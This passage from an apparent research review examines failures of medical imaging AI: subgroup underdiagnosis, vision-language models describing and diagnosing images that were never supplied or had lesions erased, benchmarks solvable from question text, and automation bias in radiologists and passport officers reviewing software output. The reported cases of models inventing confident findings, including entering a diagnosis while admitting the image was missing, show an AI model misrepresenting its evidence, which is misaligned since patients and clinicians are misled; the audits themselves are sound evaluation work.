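The group accounts for 5% of the cancers but 25% of the missed ones. Raising its sensitivity to match that of other patients would increase overall sensitivity only from 90% to 92.1%, so a developer who watches the overall figure has little reason to look for the problem.

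An audit also needs many cases to measure a model's sensitivity for a small patient group. If the group accounts for 5% of cancers, a test set with 200 cancers would have only 10 from the group. If the model found 5 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in the group would run from 19% to 81%. Measuring that sensitivity to within 10 percentage points would take about 96 cancers from the group, and so about 1,920 cancers in all. In a screening programme where 0.8% of exams involve a cancer, roughly the rate in the Norwegian data, that means about 240,000 exams.

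The researchers also have to know which group to look for. Hospital records list age and sex, but a radiologist had to go through the X-rays to mark the chest drains.

### Disagreement over underdiagnosis

A measured gap between groups may come from the test data rather than the model. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, a 2022 reply to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, argues that their test X-rays probably had the same biases as the training X-rays, because both came from the same collections. It is hard to tell how much of a gap the model causes without knowing what those biases are.

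Labelling errors can make a network appear to miss more illness in one group than in another, even when its error rates are the same in both. Suppose two groups each have 500 ill and 500 healthy patients, and a network gives "no finding" to 20% of the ill patients and 90% of the healthy ones in both groups. If the labels for the first group are correct, its measured underdiagnosis rate is 20%. In the second group, the software that extracts labels from radiologists' reports wrongly marks 50 healthy patients as ill. The network correctly gives "no finding" to 45 of them, but the audit counts these as missed diagnoses, so the measured rate is (100 + 45) / 550, or about 26%.

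Later audits examined vision-language models, which take an image and text, such as a question, and usually answer in words. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) reports large gaps between patient groups in MIMIC, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The age gap was especially wide between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40, and with about 50,000 X-rays in each of these groups, chance is not a plausible explanation. Underdiagnosis was also higher for groups defined by both race and sex, such as Black women. The labelling objection applies here too, since software extracted the MIMIC labels from reports. But the model also underdiagnosed marginalized groups more than board-certified radiologists did, which is harder to attribute to the labels.

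Even equal results across groups do not prove that a model is fair. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that when groups differ in health, a model that treats them appropriately may have different error rates for each. For instance, if one group usually sees a doctor later, its tumours will be larger and easier to find, so equal sensitivity could mean that the model is doing worse than it should for that group. When the data leave out some patients, such as those who never got an X-ray, researchers have to make assumptions about who is missing before they can interpret a gap between groups.

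### Findings in images that nobody supplied

Vision-language models can also fail when nothing about the patient or hospital is unusual. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as which type of fracture an X-ray showed, and sent them to models without the images. The questions covered 20 subjects, including several branches of medicine. They counted a response as a mirage if it described the missing image and gave no sign of uncertainty.

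The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, described a bright area in the left side of a brain on a nonexistent scan and diagnosed a stroke. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them. The models produced fewer mirages in the companies' own chat apps than through direct connections, which hospital software would probably use. But adding a line saying that the message had one attachment removed most of this advantage.

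Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro about five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. The model diagnosed a disease more often than it answered "normal", although "normal" was among the most common single answers. The diseases included emergencies such as heart attacks. If an upload fails, a model could therefore report a serious illness in a healthy patient. It could also miss a serious illness, since GPT-5 wrote a complete report on a nonexistent chest X-ray and concluded that there was no acute abnormality.

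Next, the researchers gave four models six standard benchmarks with and without the images, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end.

Mirage scores, which divide a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, overstate how much the model inferred from the text, because guessing also earns points. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 80% of the time with images could get a mirage score of 63% by guessing at random without them. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 got 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them, a mirage score of 71%. Random guessing among five options would get 20%, and subtracting that from both figures gives 23.8 / 41.5, or 57%. This suggests that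 GPT-5.1 could get more than half of its advantage over guessing from the text alone.

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt stated that the image was missing and told the model to guess. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, accuracy fell in 23 subjects, rose in 5 and stayed the same in 2. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that proceeds as if it had an image draws on patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing, but they acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism. They made this comparison with only one model, and the instruction to guess also told it to write out its reasons, which could have affected the results. Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess to find questions that don't need the image, and this result suggests that they miss some.

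Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the benchmark's private test questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. This is strong evidence that many of the answers can be inferred from the text of the questions. It is weaker evidence about the leading models, because the small model was trained on questions from the same benchmark and the comparison doesn't show whether the leading models used the images. The researchers don't claim that models never use images.

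### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) kept the question fixed and changed the X-ray to test whether models relied on the image they were given. Removing the image would have shown only how the models answer without it. The audit covered eight systems that anyone can download and used 2,548 yes-or-no questions.

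When a system correctly answered a question about a finding, the researchers replaced the X-ray with another patient's. The answer should change only if the new patient had the opposite diagnosis. The rate of changed answers for patients with the opposite diagnosis, minus the rate for patients with the same diagnosis, would be 100 points for a perfect system and 0 for one that ignored the image.

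| System | Changed, same diagnosis | Changed, opposite diagnosis | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image classifier, no text) | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

(The difference for Gemma 4 covers only questions that it answered after both swaps.)

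LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral Small 4 sometimes changed its answer when given a new X-ray, but it did so about as often when the diagnosis stayed the same as when it was reversed. The other four systems did use the X-ray, but they kept about half of their originally correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong.

Ordinary accuracy figures did not reveal this. A text-only model, which received no X-rays, scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, higher than both LLaVA-Med and Mistral Small 4. On a group of 452 questions whose correct answer was always yes, it scored 91.8%, higher than Gemma 4, because it answered yes to nearly everything.

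High confidence didn't mean that an answer depended on the relevant evidence either. Lotfinia and colleagues covered the part of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. Qwen3-VL's average confidence was 82% for correct answers that changed when this area was covered and 94% for those that stayed the same. Part of this difference is expected because hiding some of the evidence more easily changes an answer that was close to the threshold. Average confidence in wrong answers ranged from 81% to 98% across systems.

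A system may still be using the image if its answer stays the same when the marked area is covered, because an X-ray often shows signs of disease elsewhere. When two radiologists took the same test, covering the marked area changed 38% of one's correct answers and 13% of the other's. Swapping the X-ray for one with the opposite diagnosis gives better evidence, although the two X-rays may also differ in other ways, such as the tubes and wires attached to the patient.

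On a balanced set of 200 X-rays, the radiologists were right 86% and 82% of the time, and the systems were right 50% to 73% of the time. The main weakness of the systems that used the images was that they reported the finding in 40% to 49% of the patients who did not have it.

### Questions with a false premise

*MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a radiology benchmark in which some questions assume something that the image contradicts. A question might ask how large a pneumothorax is when the X-ray shows none. One of the five answer options rejects the premise, and choosing any other counts as what the researchers call a silent failure. This definition is broader than the one for silent errors because it applies however confident the model is.

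| | Correct on ordinary questions | False premises accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 53.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash were almost equally accurate on ordinary questions, but Gemini accepted many more false premises. Failures were often more common where a mistake would do more harm. GPT-4o accepted 76% of the false premises in the second-highest of five risk categories. The benchmark may exaggerate the problem, because the models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first. The human figures come from one radiologist, who did not help write the questions.

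Images do help models in other tests. In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), ten older models diagnosed 720 radiology cases from the patient's history, then again with images that a radiologist had selected. Every model's score improved by 20% to 139%. Part of this gain may come from the radiologist's having already picked the images that showed the problem. Half of the cases also came with full scans, and on those cases most models did worse with the full scan than with the selected images. No model averaged more than 1.5 out of 3 for diagnostic quality.

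### Newer models

In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) repeated the missing-image test with newer models and added a description of the patient. Each request falsely stated that an image was attached and told the model to fill in a form with a field for the diagnosis. The main experiment used 11,700 requests about chest X-rays, brain scans and skin moles.

Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always left the diagnosis blank. Claude Opus 4.7 usually did too, but when the request came from "a 65-year-old white man" asking about a "skin mole", it diagnosed melanoma 94 times out of 100. Replacing "mole" with "lesion" reduced this to zero. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every type of patient and was less sensitive to wording. When the X-ray was missing, it diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77 of 100 requests for a 32-year-old Black man and 77 of 100 for a Black woman of the same age. For a white man of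 that age, its most common answer was pneumothorax.

Vohra points out that melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans. The pattern could therefore come from accurate information about disease rates, bias in the training data, or both. In all three cases, the diagnosis gives no information about the particular patient's X-ray or skin.

In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude wrote in the explanation that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. A doctor who read the explanation would have seen this warning, but software that copied only the diagnosis field into a patient's record would have left it out.

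*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them newer still. When the researchers replaced the scan with a plain grey image, all nine models asked for a better image and none reported the finding. This is a clear improvement on the mirage results, although the tests differ. The prompt explicitly allowed the models to ask for a better image, and a grey image may be easier to recognize as a problem than a missing one.

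The models did much worse when only the lesion was missing. The researchers used software to paint over 219 lesions, such as polyps and tumours, with an imitation of the surrounding tissue. As a control, they painted over an area of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion visible.

| Model | Correct when the lesion was visible | Lesion reported after erasure | Finding reported in unedited images without a lesion |
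|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% |

Gurram and colleagues separated the effect of the lesion from the effect of editing by comparing how often models answered "absent" or were undecided after the lesion was erased and after an edit elsewhere in the image. Gemini 4 Argon gave these answers for 58.9% of images with the lesion erased and about 12% of images edited elsewhere. The model clearly used the lesion, but it still reported one in two-fifths of the images with the lesion erased. It may have relied on the surrounding tissue or on the wording of the question. In colonoscopy images with the polyp erased, the nine models were about twice as likely to answer yes when asked about any abnormality as when asked about a polyp. Some of those answers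 could have been correct, because the images might have contained another abnormality.

The erasures were also imperfect. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who didn't know which images the researchers had edited, checked 36 edited images and still found the lesion in 16. On the 20 they accepted as clear, the models reported a lesion 43% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 32% to 56%. This is good evidence that the problem is real, but 20 images are too few to measure it precisely.

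### Better labels, more hospitals and cleaner benchmarks

Better labels would settle some of these disputes. Chapagai and colleagues think their networks scored higher in Hanoi than at the NIH because the Hanoi labels were cleaner. Five radiologists had agreed on each diagnosis in Hanoi, while software produced the NIH labels. But expert labels have errors too. The two radiologists who read the 200 balanced X-rays for Lotfinia and colleagues agreed on only 81% of them.

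Another common proposal is to train on images from several hospitals. This gives a network more variety, but it can also create a shortcut, as the pneumonia audit shows. Zech and colleagues got their best internal results by combining two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia, but that network did significantly worse at a third. Developers can reduce the risk by making the disease equally common in each hospital's training images. Even then, a threshold that works at the training hospitals may fail elsewhere, as Chapagai and colleagues found with edema.

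Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning existing benchmarks. Their method, B-Clean, runs every model without images, removes each question that at least one model answers correctly, and compares the models on the remaining questions.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 81.0%, 72.8% |
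| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 68.8%, 23.2% |

The method also removes many good questions. If three models chose at random among five options, 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³) would get a correct answer from at least one model. The remaining questions are unusually hard because they include those whose wording suggests a wrong answer. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random choice on the cleaned MicroVQA. The cleaned scores are useful for comparing the models involved, as the researchers intend, but they don't measure how well a model interprets images.

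Developers can also train models to notice missing evidence. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images, and it still reported only 9.6% of the lesions that had been erased. But on 103 pairs of real colonoscopy images, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than the model it was built from. It had apparently learned something specific to edited images. A second version, also trained on unedited images, did much better on real pairs from another hospital, but it reported more erased lesions than MedScope-4B on a new set of edited images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training models to refuse when an image is blank or shows the wrong thing. The trained models still failed mostly when valid and wrong images were hard to tell apart.

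A hospital could also run each question twice, with and without the image, and distrust any answer that stays the same. Asadi and colleagues report that a system with this kind of check eliminated mirages in heart imaging without losing accuracy. However, the check would probably miss the errors on erased lesions. The newer models responded to a blank image with a request for a better one, so their two answers would differ and the wrong answer would pass the check.

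### What a clinician would have done

Audits count wrong outputs, but whether a patient comes to harm depends on how those outputs are used. A radiologist might dismiss a false alarm within seconds, order an unnecessary scan, or overlook a real tumour because the software reported nothing. The radiologists in these audits worked without seeing the models' answers, so the results don't show how they would have responded to the errors. The same error matters more when the software filters out scans it classifies as normal than when it only reorders the queue.

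Audits also don't show how often the conditions that trigger these errors occur. Suppose a hospital sends 100,000 images a year to a model and 10 of them fail to arrive. If the model invents findings 60% of the time when an image is missing, it would produce about six invented reports a year. A technician might notice that the scan was missing, or the invented report might contradict the patient's symptoms. A report of "no acute abnormality" would be harder to catch because nobody would have a reason to look again. Measuring how often clinicians catch such errors requires experiments in which they work with software output that includes known errors.

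## Experiments on human reviewers

Hospitals and identity services often rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Researchers test this safeguard by giving reviewers a mix of right and wrong outputs and counting how many of the wrong ones they overrule. Reviewers usually catch some errors, but the wrong outputs also lead them into mistakes they would have avoided by working alone. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when it is wrong.

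### Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had only simulated the system. The first 10 ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

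| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns overstates the harm from bad advice because it also includes any benefit from good advice. The researchers acknowledged that they had no readings without AI for comparison, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. If, for example, an inexperienced radiologist would have been right 60% of the time alone, good advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points and bad advice lowered it by 40.

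*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared how well the same readers found cancers with and without a commercial software product from Lunit. Ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone, then read the same 60 with the software six weeks later. The software had missed the cancer in 14 of them. The median reader found 71% of these cancers (10 of the 14) alone but only 39% (between five and six) with the software.

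Eye tracking showed only a slight drop in how much the readers searched when they used the software. On the missed cancers, they fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times per second with the software and 0.47 times without it. This 6% difference seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections, so the readers may have looked at some tumours and dismissed them.

The software had also marked something suspicious on 14 healthy women's mammograms. Readers did better on these with the software, correctly clearing 39% compared with 21% alone. One of these mammograms had marks scored 10 and 35 out of 100, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without the software and only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. But everyone used the software in the second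 round, and a general shift towards recalling fewer women would also produce fewer false alarms and more missed cancers.

False alarms can mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. The software wrongly marked some harmless variations. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

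Taib and colleagues' readers were mostly experienced, so experience may protect better against false alarms than against false reassurance. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict the effect of assistance. The two findings are compatible, because an expert may resist bad advice better but also have less to gain from good advice. Hospitals still can't assume that their senior staff are the right people to supervise the software.

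### How assistance can help on average

Software can cause these mistakes and still improve average accuracy. Suppose 1,000 women have cancer and the software marks 900 of the tumours. If seeing its output lowers radiologists' detection of the other 100 from 71% to 39%, they miss 32 more cancers. The marks would offset that loss if they raised detection of the 900 by 3.6 percentage points. But the benefit would go to different women, and some of the missed cancers are ones that a radiologist working alone would have found.

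Many experiments find that AI assistance improves reviewers' accuracy overall. At Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, and were more accurate with AI, according to Technology Networks. Eye tracking suggested that the software guided their attention to suspicious regions. That would help them find tumours the software marks, but could lead them to miss others. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, reports that AI assistance raised readers' sensitivity on X-rays by 3.6 to 13 percentage points.

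The newest products draft the whole radiology report for the radiologist to edit. On November 30, 2026, the company Aidoc announced results for First Read, its experimental product of this kind, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Specialist radiologists reviewed reports on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays without knowing which reports had started from an AI draft.

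| | With AI drafts | Without AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancies in CT reports | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Discrepancies in chest X-ray reports | 3.3% | 4.8% |

For CT, that is 20 fewer discrepancies per 1,000 reports. Aidoc has a commercial interest in the result and calls the study preliminary. Unless Aidoc assigned the drafts at random, part of the difference could come from which radiologists used them, or for which patients. The figures also don't show how often the drafts were wrong or how often radiologists corrected them, so some of the remaining 24 discrepancies per 1,000 could be errors from the drafts. The specialists judged the reports by rereading the images, so an abnormality that both they and the first radiologist missed would count as agreement.

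A well-written draft might also be more persuasive than a mark on an image. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern but says that none of the studies it identified tested this effect directly.

### Confident reviewers

People's confidence can be unreliable on the same kinds of images as a model's, so reviewers may not realise when they should ask a colleague or order another test. Researchers from the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital asked 28 radiologists and 50 other medical professionals, including orthopaedists and paediatricians, whether bone X-rays showed a tumour. On the hardest X-rays, participants were right only about 37% of the time but remained about 80% confident, as Gueta (2026) reports in ynet's *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success*.

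Guessing between two possible answers would have been right about half the time, so the hard X-rays must have looked like the opposite diagnosis. Similarly, the classifier that Bungert and colleagues tested misclassified some malignant skin lesions as benign. If the same images mislead both the software and the reviewer, the reviewer's agreement adds little evidence that the software is right.

### Passport officers and lookalikes

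Comparing strangers' faces is harder than most people expect, even for professionals. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 30 officers at their desks in the Sydney Passport Office. Students approached them as applicants, each with a numbered card. When the officer typed in the number, a laptop showed a photo of either that student or a lookalike, and the officer had ten seconds to view it. The students didn't know which photo had appeared, so their behaviour could not reveal the answer.

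The officers rejected 6% of the genuine photos and accepted 14% of the photos of lookalikes. The test was easier than their real work because the photos were only a few days old. The researchers also had to pick each lookalike from a small and varied group of students, whereas a fraudster can search more widely.

Practice did not seem to help. The officers in White and colleagues' tests had been in the job for an average of more than eight years, but length of service did not predict accuracy. In a second test, 27 officers did about as well overall as 38 students, although the officers took longer. On a standard face-matching test, officers scored 79.2%, compared with 81.3% for the general population. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely learn whether their decisions were right. An officer who accepts an impostor therefore usually has no chance to learn from the mistake.

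Good software may already be better at matching faces than the people who check its results. In the US government's selfie tests, Shufti's product falsely matched 0.02% of strangers of similar age, sex and race. The false match rate in the Australian test of human reviewers was 14%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different photos and the Australian researchers chose lookalikes by eye. But the gap is large enough that sending doubtful matches to ordinary staff could make decisions worse.

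Face recognition can also leave people with the hardest comparisons. When someone applies for a passport, software may search the photos of existing passport holders for a duplicate and give staff a list of the closest candidates. The software selects these candidates because they look like the applicant, so even the wrong ones are convincing. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) found in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* that trained staff made mistakes on about half of these lists. They did no better than untrained students, although they checked an average of 60 lists a day at work.

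### Labels that change what people see

Officers who supervise automated passport gates see the software's decision along with the two faces. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) imitated this with students and 210 pairs of photos, of which only 15 showed different people. Each pair was labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved". The table shows how often students judged the faces correctly.

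| Instruction | Pair | Right label | Unresolved | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check the labels | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The bottom row is the most worrying for security. Students checking the labels accepted 52% of the pairs showing different people as matches when the pairs were wrongly labelled "same", compared with 31% when the label had no verdict.

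In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann removed all the wrong labels from the first two-thirds of the task and told students whether each answer in that part was correct. In the final third, a wrong label reduced accuracy by 25 percentage points for same-person pairs and 39 points for different-person pairs, compared with a right label. Each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people in the final third, so the 39-point estimate depends on 30 judgements. The direction of the effect is still plausible, because people have good reason to trust a system that is nearly always right and so are less likely to catch its occasional mistakes.

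The participants were students, not border officers, but the Sydney results give little reason to expect officers to be much better at comparing faces. The real job could be harder, since one person may monitor up to seven gates at once, according to Fysh and Bindemann.

These face studies did not test whether reviewers can judge if an identity card is genuine, which is a different skill. A reviewer who has only a phone photo can't tilt the card to see a hologram. A study of fabricated X-rays gives a rough idea of how well experts spot fake images when nobody has warned them. Only 7 of 17 radiologists noticed that some of the X-rays were synthetic, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). Once the radiologists knew, they classified 75% of images correctly in one set and 70% in the other. A document reviewer has the advantage of expecting fakes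 but may see very few.

### Rare errors and faster reading

People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says that missed findings rise as disease becomes less common. About 0.4% of people in a North American screening population have cancer. If software removed half of the exams as normal without removing any cancers, still only 0.8% of the remaining exams would be from people with cancer.

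The experiments contain far more errors than this. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the suggestions shown to radiologists were wrong on 30% of mammograms after the initial set, and in Taib and colleagues' test the software was wrong 47% of the time. Frequent errors could make reviewers suspicious and so better at catching them. But people who review at work may have used a particular product long enough to know where it fails, which participants in a short experiment have no chance to learn.

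Speed may be another cause of missed errors. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists read 50 X-rays alone and then a different 50 with AI. Their average score rose from 597 to 619, while the time per X-ray fell from about 66 seconds to 39. Practice may explain some of this, because the radiologists always used the AI second. In another study, AI-written drafts cut five radiologists' average reading time for chest X-rays by 42%, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Some of that time was probably saved on typing. But if radiologists also spend less time looking at the image, they have less chance to notice what the software left out. Fysh and Bindemann cite earlier experiments in which time pressure and long sessions made people worse at matching faces.

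### A review queue without the confident errors

The reviewers in these experiments saw the cases that the software got wrong, but in selective classification, a person sees only the cases with low confidence scores, and the software decides the rest.

Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases and gets 1,000 of them wrong. It refers the 2% of cases with the lowest confidence scores to a person. Of the errors, 800 have high confidence scores and 200 have low ones.

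| | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to a person | 2,000 | 200 |
| Decided by the software | 98,000 | 800 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 |

A perfect reviewer would correct all 200 errors in the queue, which is 20% of the total. In general,

share of errors caught = share of cases referred × error rate in the queue / overall error rate

Here the largest share of errors that review can catch is 0.02 × 0.10 / 0.01 = 0.20. More training or time cannot raise this figure, because the other 800 errors never reach the reviewer. A real reviewer would also miss some of the 200 that do. If all the errors were impostors, and the reviewer caught 69% of those 200, as students did for unresolved pairs in Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, the review would catch 138 errors, or about 14% of the total.

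The number of corrections doesn't show how many errors are among the 98,000 cases outside the queue. A manager may still conclude that the safeguard works, because the queue contains ten times as many errors as 2,000 random cases would and the reviewer overturns one referral in ten.

The share of errors a reviewer would catch depends on how well the confidence score ranks errors. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's test on everyday photographs, a perfect reviewer who checked the 6.8% of images with the lowest confidence scores would have caught 45% of the errors. Medical models can do much worse. In Chapagai and colleagues' Hanoi test, a radiologist who reviewed the half of one network's flags with the lowest confidence scores would have missed 37% of the false flags.

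Also reviewing a random sample of the cases that the software decided by itself would reveal the problem. If reviewers checked 2,000 of these 98,000 cases and had a reliable way to establish the correct answer, they would expect to find about 16 errors. That would correct very few of the 800 errors, but it would let the operator estimate the total at between about 450 and 1,300, which isn't possible from the referral queue alone.

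### Remedies

The simplest proposal is for reviewers to make their own judgement before they see the software's. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends this in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* as the easiest protection against anchoring, the tendency to stick too close to the first answer one sees. Taib and colleagues' results support the idea indirectly, since their readers, when reading alone, found far more of the cancers the software missed. Fysh and Bindemann describe an earlier experiment in which people and algorithms judged faces separately, and combining their answers gave near-perfect results.

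Reading an image before seeing the AI output only helps if the reviewer doesn't then abandon a correct answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they revised their mammogram readings after seeing AI output. Some said it had pointed out something they had overlooked. Others changed their rating because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Trust in the AI was the main reason when they changed only their confidence. A clinic could preserve more of the first reading's value by recording it and sending disagreements to a second radiologist, as some screening programmes do.

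Telling reviewers to ignore software output that they can still see is less promising. In Fysh and Bindemann's first experiment, students told to ignore the labels were still 8 to 9 percentage points less accurate when the labels were wrong than when they were right. The gap was 19 to 22 points among students told to check the labels. But the two groups' accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

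Explanations of AI predictions have had mixed results. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, some with AI predictions about the cause. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. A standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not offset the harm.

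Heatmaps did better in a small mammography study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI ratings, then with AI ratings and heatmaps. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the ratings by one category. Heatmaps reduced automation bias from 41.7% to 20.0% among the two least experienced radiologists. Across all six, about one in five of the altered cases still led to a biased decision.

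The gain may be smaller in a clinic, for two reasons. The radiologists always saw the heatmaps last, after they had already read each mammogram twice. And if the researchers altered only the ratings and kept the original model's heatmaps, the two would sometimes have conflicted, which would have given the radiologists a clue. When a model makes a real mistake, its heatmap and rating agree, and the heatmap may show no sign of the error, as in Chapagai and colleagues' tests.

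According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch has suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test these measures. Showing probabilities could make reviewers more cautious about uncertain cases, but a silent error would have a high probability, which might make them trust the wrong answer more.

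The evidence on training is discouraging so far. Nearly all the Sydney officers had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature, which did not appear to help. White, Kemp and colleagues think training with feedback is more promising, although its benefits have been modest. Feedback could also do harm if people practise with the software's labels on the screen, because they may learn that following the label is usually right. Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment fits this explanation, but they introduced feedback and removed the wrong labels at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

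Hiring people who are good at matching faces may work better than training them. Some of the Sydney officers matched every face correctly, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would score 50%. White, Kemp and colleagues note that people tend to get similar scores when they repeat a test, and argue that agencies should recruit for this ability. They did not test whether a team selected this way catches more impostors at work.

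Operators could also insert known forgeries or scans with confirmed diagnoses into the normal workload. Reviewers would then get some of the feedback that passport officers lack, and managers could measure how many errors each reviewer misses. None of these experiments compared reviewers who receive such test cases with reviewers who don't. Measuring one reviewer's accuracy would take many test cases, since a reviewer who catches all 30 inserted fakes could still be missing nearly 10% of similar ones.

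### Differences from real work

Participants in an experiment know that their answers won't affect a patient or let an impostor across a border. They may therefore take less care than they would at work, or they may take more because someone is marking their answers. They also usually have to answer on the spot, whereas a radiologist in a clinic can order another scan. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* adds that results may depend on when the AI output appears, how the screen presents it, and whether the tool is experimental or approved.

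The choice of errors also matters, because a researcher who alters a rating can put the mistake on a mammogram that any radiologist could read correctly. Real software errors are more likely to involve unusual or ambiguous images, which people also find difficult. The median reader in Taib and colleagues' study overlooked 29% of the cancers that the software had missed, even when working without it.

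## Medical and identity systems observed in daily use

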